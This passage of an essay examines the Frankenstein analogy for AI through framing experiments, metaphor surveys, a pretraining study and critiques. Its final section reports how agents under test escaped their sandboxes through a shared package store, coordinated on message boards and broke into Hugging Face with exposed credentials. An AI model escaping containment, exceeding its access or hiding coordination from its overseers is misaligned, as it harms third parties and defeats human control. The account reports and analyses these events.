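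Nisbet and Scheufele also list a separate frame for public accountability, which covers ownership, control and the responsible use of power. Much of what people say about Victor's duties, or about who should be liable when a chatbot hurts someone, fits this frame even when the speaker mentions Frankenstein. Experiments on the runaway-science frame therefore test how people respond to a story about something dangerous getting loose, and provide little evidence about how they respond when told that its maker abandoned it.

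*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how the frame affects opinion about AI. In March 2020 a survey organisation questioned 1,936 American adults, chosen to represent the country. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither. Participants also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly robots, or the killer machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or saw no picture. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

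On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the sentences had no effect. Neither average differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence. The experiment therefore shows that a frightening sentence leaves people slightly less favourable to AI than a hopeful one does, but not that it turns them against AI.

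The pictures, even those of killer machines from films, made no reliable difference by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines beside the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants beside the hopeful one. With 16 combinations and only about 120 people in each, the gap between the highest and lowest probably exaggerates the effect. But the pattern makes sense, because without a caption people can interpret a picture of a robot in different ways.

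Bingaman and colleagues note that their participants read a sentence or two once and answered immediately, so the results don't show how years of headlines might affect people. They add that research on nanotechnology suggests frames work better when they describe a specific risk to the reader rather than a broad one. The sentence about the end of humanity describes a very broad risk, and it doesn't mention Frankenstein. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of AI by which to judge such a slogan.

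### Fear measured separately

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) measured fear as well as opinion in two later experiments from Germany, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. They recruited participants in August 2025, when chatbots were familiar. Participants read full articles instead of single sentences and answered questions about trust instead of support for research, so the experiments are a related test rather than a replication.

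In the first experiment, 862 people read a news story about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and the question of who is accountable. When the article described the chatbot in neutral words, trust in it was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress version. When the article called the chatbot warm and empathetic, or precise and objective, the published coefficients imply almost no difference between the two versions. Fear did not explain the difference in trust found with the neutral wording.

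In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk, and then questioned a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. Readers of the risk article were more afraid, and people who were more afraid trusted the chatbot a little less. But the added fear accounted for a difference in trust of only about 0.05 points out of seven, and overall trust did not differ reliably between the two groups. An article can change how afraid people are but hardly affect how much they trust a system once they have used it.

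The German results have two weaknesses. There was no neutral article, so it is impossible to tell whether one text frightened its readers or the other calmed them. Many participants also seem to have answered carelessly. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the respondents in each experiment. They reasonably relaxed the rule before analysing any data, but inattentive readers would make any effect of wording look smaller than it is.

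### Understanding and attention

Less fear does not imply better understanding, since understanding a danger better may make a person more afraid of it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring understanding, although it tested several short definitions of AI rather than stories. Afterwards, 21 per cent of participants said that their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious.

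This result is relevant to the Frankenstein analogy because the story leads people to imagine a sentient being with a grievance. If plain definitions weaken that image of AI, the analogy may strengthen it, but this is a guess that still needs testing. People's reports that their understanding has changed are also poor evidence that it has improved. In a better experiment, researchers would give one group an article that compares an AI system to Frankenstein's creature and another group the same article without the comparison. They would then ask both groups what the system could do, how it could cause harm and what would prevent that harm.

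None of these experiments can show whether the comparison attracts attention, because the researchers gave their text to people who had already agreed to read it. A newspaper could test this by showing some visitors a headline with the word "Frankenstein" and others a headline without it, then comparing how many in each group opened the story.

### Frankenstein syndrome

Isaac Asimov said that the public had a Frankenstein complex, but he did not measure it. The roboticist Tatsuya Nomura, Dag Sverre Syrdal and their colleagues later developed the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire to measure a similar idea. Respondents rate how far they agree with 30 statements about humanoid robots. Some statements express unease about making such machines at all, and others concern social harms such as lost jobs. The rest are favourable, for instance about the motives of the people who develop robots or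 the help that robots could give in daily life.

Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn used the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire in an online survey in Britain and Japan, published in 2015, and found the British respondents more negative about humanoid robots than the Japanese. This suggests that fear of these robots is stronger in some places than in others, but it doesn't show that Shelley's novel causes the difference. The two countries also differ in their industries, their other stories about robots and much else, and a survey of only two countries can't separate these possible causes.

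The questionnaire's name is also misleading. "Syndrome" suggests an illness, but a person who agrees that robots will take jobs may be making a forecast, which may be right. In addition, the questions are about machines with human-like bodies, so the scores may not apply to a chatbot or to an agent that runs on a distant server.

### What people compare AI to when nobody prompts them

All these surveys supply the frightening idea and ask people to react. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like". Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans online, in samples that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to sort these by similarity of meaning, then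 merged the results by hand into 20 groups.

About 10 per cent of the answers compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife. Another 10 per cent compared it to a brain, 9 per cent to a search engine and 8 per cent to an assistant. There was no group for monsters. The closest was probably robots, also at 8 per cent, which included both the Terminator and harmless machines. Genies and other magical beings made up 4 per cent, animals 2 per cent, and characters from folklore, including angels and devils, 1 per cent. Thieves came last at 0.5 per cent, or 57 people. A few participants expressed something like Shelley's theme, including one who compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite.

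Monster-like images were therefore rare compared with tool-like ones, perhaps partly because respondents had to give the best metaphor for "how AI works", which invites people to describe a mechanism rather than a threat. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of the 20 groups, and some of those may have described creatures. The survey ended two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the same question might get different answers now.

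Cheng and colleagues also asked how far people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3 per cent, and scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI sound explained a further 6 per cent. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. But Cheng and colleagues caution that they cannot tell what causes what. Someone may distrust AI because they think of it as a thief, or may call it a thief because they already distrust it.

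During the survey, metaphors that made AI sound human became 34 per cent more common, and the average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41 per cent. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants increased, while comparisons to computers and search engines declined. Cheng and colleagues worry that this will lead people to rely too much on systems that make mistakes. Under the Frankenstein complex, by contrast, people would fear machines more as they seemed more human.

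### A stigma on scientists?

Even if the public rarely thinks of monsters unprompted, the comparison could still affect the scientists it is applied to. *Why Frankenstein is a Stigma Among Scientists* (Nagy, Wylie and colleagues, 2017) argues that the Frankenstein myth has become a stigma, which it defines as a socially constructed label that sorts a group of people by negative judgments. According to the essay, people apply the label mainly to scientists who create, modify or imitate life, and so to those working in cloning, genetic engineering, robotics and AI. Scientists who expect the label may assume that the public will reject whatever they say, and so stop trying to explain their work. The essay uses "myth" to mean the popular story of a mad scientist, and a footnote describes Shelley's novel as much more nuanced.

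The essay supports this argument with examples and earlier research but no new measurements, and one of its examples fits badly. In 2016 a group of neuroscientists published an open letter about the risks of stimulating one's own brain without medical supervision. The letter did not mention Frankenstein, but *Popular Science* covered it by telling readers that Dr Frankenstein had played with electrodes and that they should not "be that guy". The magazine used the comparison to pass on the scientists' own warning, and it cast the amateur at home as Frankenstein.

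Studies of what people think of scientists have found both distrust and trust. *The (im-)moral scientist?* (Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine, 2022) describes earlier work in which people thought scientists likely to violate norms of purity, to put knowledge before morality and even to be dangerous. But in a new study reported in the paper, 140 students in Amsterdam rated a typical scientist 5.1 out of 7 for honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness, higher than an atheist and about the same as a religious person. Ratings differed more by employer, with a university scientist scoring 5.7 and a scientist in the pharmaceutical industry 4.1.

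A stigma against scientists in general should have lowered both scores. The result looks more like suspicion of commercial motives, which Victor does not have. That suspicion might extend to AI researchers, since companies build the most powerful systems, but students' views of drug companies may not extend to software companies. Rutjens and colleagues did not ask about Frankenstein, so they tested only whether scientists are stigmatized, not whether the story contributes to the stigma.

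### Twelve interviews

For *Facing the Pariah of Science* (2019), Nagy, Wylie and colleagues interviewed scientists at a public university in the United States. They emailed 81 researchers, and 12 agreed to talk for about an hour each. All 12 had worked in research for more than ten years, in fields that included genetic engineering, cancer biology, robotics and AI. The interviewers asked what the word "Frankenstein" brought to mind, how the scientists saw Victor, and how they would avoid his mistakes if he worked in their field.

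Most of the 12 accepted the story as a warning, and eight saw Victor as an irresponsible scientist who loses control of his experiment. A cancer biologist saw a lesson about arrogance, and said that researchers who think their work is great can forget the suffering it may cause. An AI researcher said that scientists had created some monsters in the past, and recommended being "brutally honest" and self-critical. All 12 agreed that scientists need strict rules. They also admired some things about Victor, mainly his curiosity and the excitement of his discovery.

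The scientists rejected the comparison with Victor Frankenstein. A microbiologist who works on genetically modified plants said that Victor had hidden from public scrutiny, whereas she felt obliged to justify her work. She also rejected the idea that the story is about playing God, preferring to read it as a story about unintended consequences. Two of the scientists said that nobody applied the comparison to their own research, which is evidence that the stigma isn't universal. An evolutionary scientist said that a much better system now prevents researchers from doing harm. Nagy and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2018, three months before He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited twins.

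Eleven of the 12 scientists believed that the public relies on images from popular media because it lacks technical knowledge. One engineer who connects devices to the nervous system avoided the word "cyborg" for this reason. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected a few years later suggest that the scientists overestimated the problem, at least for AI. Much of the scientists' own picture of the story also came from the films. A roboticist's first associations included Igor, the assistant, who does not appear in the novel, and the microbiologist admitted that she remembered little of the story.

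Twelve interviews can show what kinds of view exist and how scientists reason about them, but not how common each view is. Even in a random sample, a result of eight out of 12 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 90 per cent. This sample was not random, since 69 of the 81 did not take part, and those who did may have been more interested in ethics or had more complaints about the public. None of the 12 was interviewed as a representative of a company that builds AI.

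The interviews also recorded only what people said, not what they did. Nagy and colleagues suggest using Victor in training as an example of a scientist nobody wants to become. But the comparison could just as easily make researchers complacent as careful. A scientist who works in a team and follows the rules can truthfully say he is nothing like Victor, and the colleagues who kept quiet about He Jiankui could have said the same. To find out which effect the story has, someone would have to teach it to one group of researchers but not another, then compare how many hazards each group identified in the same research proposal.

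### Stories about AI as training data

Stories about AI may also affect AI systems, because language models learn to predict text that includes fiction and arguments about dangerous machines. If most of the training text about AI systems describes them as deceitful, a model may answer deceitfully when a user addresses it as an AI. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled study of how writing about AI in the training text affects a model. They trained four language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The first learned from web text with no special selection. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such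 as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the third, they added invented documents in which AI systems misbehave, and for the fourth, documents in which they behave well. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the text and included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Only the first set of questions had situations like those in the invented documents, so the second set shows whether an effect spreads to other kinds of situations.

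| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points in the situations they covered and had no effect in others. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the third model may have been closer to indifferent than to malicious. The good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, and this effect extended to situations they did not cover. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees its appeal and decides against it.

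The models then received the further training that developers normally give a model before release, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 9 per cent of the time. The third model now did better than the first, reversing the original result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But the harmful effect lasted in some versions where the bad examples came only near the end of the first stage of training.

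These figures come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is different from carrying out actions with real tools. Training was also too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance. The good examples did not protect models from the effect that Betley and colleagues found, in which training on insecure code led to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

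Results about AI stories in general do not show how Shelley's novel affects AI models. The added documents depicted AI systems in situations close to the test questions, whereas *Frankenstein* contains no AI and its creature is a living being who suffers. The filtering experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction either, because the filter also removed ordinary discussion of AI. Measuring the novel's influence would require training models with and without the book, its retellings and the many articles that compare AI to the creature.

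The experiment suggests a remedy if frightening stories turn out to affect models. Adding good examples to the training data lowered misaligned choices much more than removing most discussion of AI, which lowered them by 14 points, and the good examples worked without any filtering. If that holds for larger models, developers could address the problem in their own training data, and writers would not need to avoid frightening stories.

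## Where the comparison fails for AI, and the charge that it spreads vague fear

Even people who take the Frankenstein analogy seriously, without great fear, may learn nothing from it about what to do. James Cham, a venture capitalist, made this complaint in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog. Cham called *Frankenstein* a terrific book that drew on people's concern about electricity, but said it "didn't help anyone really come up with better policies" for dealing with electricity. He worried that many critics of AI were doing the same.

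Bare electrical wires killed people and faulty wiring burned down buildings. Engineers reduced these dangers with insulation, fuses and wiring codes, none of which anyone could have learned from the novel. The example is slightly unfair to Shelley, who was writing about the making of a living being, some sixty years before the first public power stations. But the complaint fits later uses of the story better, such as the alarm over IVF and the exchange between Ruben Gallego and JD Vance, who both cast AI developers as Victor but disagreed about regulation.

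### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in catastrophic AI risk, tries to keep films and novels out of the argument for it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he recalls that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people usually replied by naming *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They did not believe the films were true, but they asked whether a smart AI had not led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it were a historical case. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was not real. Anyone who argues about what Clerval would have done if Victor had confided in him can make this mistake too.

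Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Shelley could not write that the creature had a 40 per cent chance of turning to murder. Each detail makes a story more vivid but also makes the whole story less likely to come true.

Yudkowsky expresses this in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of remaining possibilities. For example, asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, means jumping to a 100-bit proposition, one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities (a 31-digit number). It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these to four. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why he thinks most of the work lies in deciding which possibilities deserve attention, a step that a familiar story lets people skip.

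Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people choose comparisons for the feeling they produce. His examples include alien species, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a careful upbringing could fail, but it gives no reason to think that an AI's training probably will fail.

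The same objection applies to Shelley's novel. The European Parliament's recital on robots lists Frankenstein's monster next to Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue comes to life and marries him. Both stories are about an artificial being, but neither contains evidence about whether a language model will resemble the monster or the statue.

Barnett wants people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about real systems. He also describes what he expects, AI systems "born directly into our society" and working alongside people everywhere, though he calls this a picture rather than an argument. A commenter replied that Barnett's "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends hides its reasoning, whereas an analogy at least makes the argument clear. That criticism is fair. Barnett also expected engineering to determine the systems' behaviour directly, which is harder to accept given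 OpenAI's admission that its models took actions it did not intend. But even if his alternative is weak, comparisons with a chimpanzee or Frankenstein's creature are still not evidence about AI.

In a 2018 interview for Alphr's *Frankenstein, AI and humanity's love of fearing technology*, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI, found few matches between the details of Frankenstein and those of AI. She said that very few AI researchers claim to be creating life. She also contrasted the creature, which learns by living near people and listening to them, with machine learning, which adjusts a program through enormous repetition. The Go champion Lee Sedol had played about 5,000 games, she said, while AlphaGo, the program that beat him, had played several million against itself.

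Language models have since narrowed this gap a little, because they learn from human writing, as the creature does from the books he finds. But he finds only three, and a language model needs vastly more text. Kathryn Harkup, who wrote a book about the science in the novel, told Alphr about a more useful resemblance. Victor assumes that the creature will love him and is shocked when the creature does not. Developers can make a similar untested assumption about their system, whether or not it is alive.

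### The mapping, feature by feature

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* sets out the differences between AI and biological dangers one at a time. The Frankenstein analogy needs the same treatment, because it depends on a mapping, a list of which part of the novel stands for which part of the real case, and the parts can fail separately. If each of the six features below independently had a 50% chance of applying to AI, the chance that all six applied would be 1 in 64. But the narrower claim that makers can lose control depends on only one or two of the features, so it can be true even if the others don't apply.

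| In the novel / in AI | What holds | What fails | Wrong policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maker / many firms and states | A few people take risks for many who never agreed to them | Victor's method dies with him; rival developers use similar methods | Stop or punish one company and the danger ends |
| One creature / many copies | The thing made can act where its maker is not watching | The creature has one body and one history; copies of a model run in many places and share its faults | Treat each failure as one rogue individual and hunt it down |
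| Visible monstrosity / useful products | People judge by appearances | The creature's face drives people away; AI products attract them | Guard against frightening machines and trust friendly ones |
| Revenge / misaligned aims | The thing made acts against its maker's wishes | Harm needs no grievance, since training can reward the wrong behaviour | Kindness is enough to make a system safe, or a system without feelings cannot be dangerous |
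| Instant abandonment / continuous commercial control | Makers can neglect duties that begin once the work succeeds | Companies go on running, updating and selling their systems | Keep the maker involved and the public is safe |
| Secret work / public competition | Outsiders learn important facts late | Companies announce their goals and compete to reach them | Disclosure is enough |

Victor ends his line of research by keeping his method secret, which no AI company can do because its competitors are doing similar work. A law aimed only at the most prominent company would probably move much of that work to the others. Blame is also harder to assign, because a harmful act may involve the company that trained a model, a business that built a product on it and a customer who gave it an instruction. Shelley's novel has no counterpart to the business or the customer.

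AI models can be copied, which makes them more dangerous than the creature in one way and easier to manage in another. The creature kills his victims one at a time, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy at once. But a developer can also run a model thousands of times in tests and learn a good deal about how the released copies will behave, while Victor could not test the creature before bringing him to life. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can withdraw or replace every copy at once, but it cannot recall weights it has published. A legislator who pictures the hunt for a single creature might overlook this difference.

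In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), the literary scholar Michael Falk argues that people with "Frankenstein Syndrome", his term for the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control, overlook the systems already in use. His main example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a competition in 2014. It scored about 93 per cent on 150,000 new pictures, but it had only 1,000 categories and no way to tell that a picture belonged to none of them, so it confidently gave absurd answers when shown something unfamiliar. Falk points out that related programs were identifying people in airports and judging whether defendants would skip bail.

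A program like GoogLeNet will never plot against anyone, but its mistakes can still lead to the wrong person being jailed. Falk is right that this problem needs its own rules. He assumes that fear of superhuman machines distracts from it, which is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. Loss of control also looks less remote than when he wrote, because AI agents have since broken out of their test environments.

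A company with commercial control of its AI system can correct it but also has a reason to keep selling it. Clive Hamilton's version of the story, in which Waldman stays to glory in the creature, is closer to this than Shelley's. That control is also incomplete. OpenAI was running the agent that entered the Medicare portal but did not notice the entry at the time. Telling such a company to stay close to its creation would change little, because it already does, so the public needs someone outside the company to check its work.

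The secrecy row needs care because the usual correction is also flawed. Daniel Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, cites earlier work on the metaphor of an AI "race", which emphasises speed at the expense of safety and ethics. A legislator who thinks of a secret laboratory may conclude that publication will solve the problem, and one who thinks of a race may conclude that the country must win it. Both would overlook that a company that finds a dangerous weakness may need to tell the authorities at once and the public only after someone has repaired it.

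### Fear dismissed as an old myth

The novel can also mislead people who want to play down the danger. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that the fear of being destroyed by our own technology "is deeply coded into our culture", and traced it from the Greek myth of Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. He accepted that such myths may exist to make people consider the risks of new inventions, but argued that in practice they inflame emotion. He summarized the novel as a story in which people develop a technology for eternal life, which then tries to destroy them, but Shelley's Victor makes one mortal being, who asks him for a companion.

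Andreessen returned to the theme that October in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Paige Hagy (2023), he urged people to get past the myth of Prometheus and named Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator as versions of it. Including Oppenheimer weakens his case somewhat, because J. Robert Oppenheimer was a real person who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The argument was still circulating in January 2026, when the firm reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast about the original essay.

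Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Probability theory shows what the origin of a fear can and cannot establish. Let D stand for "AI is dangerous" and F for "people fear AI". Then:

odds of D given F = odds of D beforehand × P(F if D) / P(F if not D)

Suppose Andreessen is right that old stories make people fear AI whether or not it is dangerous. The two probabilities on the right are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Public fear would be evidence of neither danger nor safety. The fear's age does not make it false, and the same is true of the ancient hope that machines will end human toil.

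Andreessen has a better argument when he says that every important new technology, including electric lighting, cars and radio, set off a panic. If most alarms were false, a new one deserves less weight. But a fair count would include justified alarms, such as those over asbestos and leaded petrol. Cars are a poor example because they kill more than a million people a year. Societies accepted them but added licences, seat belts and crash tests, roughly the kind of policy that Cham found missing from *Frankenstein*.

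Andreessen concedes that a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. He accuses some of his opponents of profiting from fear, but adds that questioning motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve consideration on their merits. His own arguments deserve the same, even though he invests in technology companies.

Andreessen's main argument is that killer AI is a "category error". AI is mathematics and code, he writes, so it is not alive, has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will. This corrects anyone who expects a machine to seek revenge as the creature does. But a thing does not have to be alive to work against somebody. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent and still makes the moves that beat him. Misalignment does not require feelings either, and nobody supposes that OpenAI's agent felt ill will toward Medicare. Barnett, who objects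 to most analogies used by people worried about AI, also thinks the toaster comparison has obvious flaws. Andreessen therefore cannot rule out the danger by observing that software is not alive, though none of this shows that AI will kill everyone.

He also asks the people who warn of catastrophe what their testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that danger was near. This demand is reasonable and close to Cham's. Researchers have begun to meet it for some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. Nobody can test human extinction in an experiment, so the last steps of the argument will remain much less certain than the early ones.

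### Which replies answer the charge

Cham complained about policy, so anyone who replies has to name something people would do differently because of the comparison. The usual reply is that a story draws attention to a problem before anyone has worked out the details.

*AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, gives this some support. Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which metaphors affect policy, from the inventions that attract investment to how judges apply old laws. At one stage, metaphors affect which subjects governments take up. He reports an argument that vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but that similar language worked less well against "killer robots".

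Attention therefore helps sometimes, but somebody still has to work out the policy, as the Cambridge review board did after Vellucci talked of monsters. Maas also describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus were more likely to favour measures like those used in public health, but most of them still preferred tougher law enforcement. Like the experiments on frightening texts about AI, this suggests that one image usually changes opinion only a little.

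Maas offers a stronger reply when he shows that lawmakers and courts will use some metaphor anyway. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics of that description compare a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If a judge accepts the collage comparison, copying looks obvious, whereas measuring a picture may not infringe copyright. Anyone who persuades a legislator to drop the Frankenstein comparison should therefore consider which one will replace it.

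One likely replacement is "product". Maas notes that treating AI as a product brings it under product-safety law, which may not address risks that arise during development. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an unreleased system under evaluation, so a regulator who waited for a finished product would have acted too late. Victor's creature also escapes before Victor has shown him to anyone. Here the Frankenstein analogy does point to a different policy, which is to begin oversight inside the laboratory. This is the closest Maas's material comes to answering Cham, although the Medicare breach supports the policy far better than the novel does.

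People use the Frankenstein analogy to predict that a neglected system will take revenge, or that stopping one maker will stop the work, and these predictions can be false. Maas's view that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, therefore applies only to metaphors that merely describe. The analogy also offers less guidance on remedies than other comparisons do, since the novel's nearest equivalent to a regulator is the Geneva magistrate, who can do nothing. By contrast, the Rockefeller Foundation lists calls for "a Supreme Court" for algorithms and an institutional review board for uses of data. Either may fit AI badly, but a legislator would know what kind of body to set up.

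Another reply is that the novel shows what drives people to make dangerous things. Victor wants glory, and a reader who has seen how that affects his judgment may look harder at an executive who promises to transform the world. This can support the rule that makers should not be the only judges of their own work. But Victor has no investors or competitors, so a reader who looks only for his kind of ambition may miss the pressure on companies to make money and keep up with rivals.

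The story may also strengthen the motive it exposes. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) argues that AI Frankenstein stories warn of destruction but emphasize much more how thrilling the future will be. Its best example comes from another novel, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), for which he invented the metaverse, an immersive virtual world. The novel's metaverse is full of inequality, and a virus there can infect a user's brain. Mark Zuckerberg later spent billions of dollars trying to build a metaverse, and Stephenson went to work on one as well. This example shows that a warning can also work as an advertisement, though it cannot establish how often that happens.

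Fiction is better at raising moral questions before anyone can put them in technical terms. *Analogy bank for AI safety* points out that a simple comparison can persuade someone that a kind of thing exists. For example, reminding people of cigarettes might change their minds if they doubt that any technology could do more harm than good. Shelley's novel similarly let readers grasp that a maker could owe something to what he has made, long before anyone had built a machine to which the idea might apply. Yudkowsky's and Barnett's objections do not apply to this use of the story, because it is meant to show only that such a duty is possible. Using the story this way only partly answers Cham, since a legislator would still need to know which systems have interests and what those interests require.

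### A diagnosis instead of a warning

Nina da Hora's *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), accepted for a June 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, comes closer to a full answer. Da Hora uses the novel to examine how facial recognition works. Victor takes bodies apart and assembles the pieces into something new, and she traces the same steps in the software.

A surveillance picture consists of about two million pixel values. The program finds a face, marks five points on it, and rotates and crops it into a standard pose of 12,544 pixels. It then reduces the face to a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar that list is to another face's. If the similarity passes a threshold that someone has chosen, the program reports a match. In da Hora's mapping, the creature is the embedding, and the creator is the institution's whole system for producing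 and using it. The person who suffers is the one whose face was turned into the embedding.

This mapping is specific enough to criticise and to act on. Da Hora reports that police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least eight people, all of them Black, because of false matches. One was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for thirty hours. When he told an officer that he was not the man in the picture, the officer replied, "The computer says it's you." Da Hora uses the case to show that the system gives the person no way to contest the result. Most of this detail comes from her knowledge of the software, but the novel helps her to ask who can answer back. Unlike the creature, who can accuse Victor to his face, an embedding cannot speak, as she notes.

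Da Hora concludes that institutions should abandon this kind of identification, because even a more accurate program would take faces apart and treat the resulting numbers as the person. The novel does not support her on this point. She writes that Victor fails because he refuses to respond to the creature, not because he creates him. If so, the equivalent duty for a police force is to respond, for instance by forbidding arrests based on a match alone and giving people a quick way to challenge a match. Her better argument for abolition, which does not rely on Shelley, is that institutions use each improvement in accuracy to justify spreading the technology further. Researchers could check that claim against records of where and when police forces adopted it.

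## From the story to a specific safety analysis: a worked example

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Gary Franks was thinking of attacks like this when he compared the heads of AI companies to Victor. Two long reports published on 26 August together give enough detail to analyse the event twice, once with the Frankenstein story and once without it.

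The first is OpenAI's technical report on its own failure. The second is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it.

### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, closed environments that should have cut each agent off from the internet and from other agents. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators,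 estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

The trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a file it needed. Others found these notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic put the store out of service. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The company rebuilt it with tighter rules and resumed its cyber tests on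 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day, and one of them started a new message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on it by 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of those systems and copy four private collections of code.

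Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm about agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure led its staff back to ExploitGym. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel them, they learned that it had already cancelled some after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public a day later.

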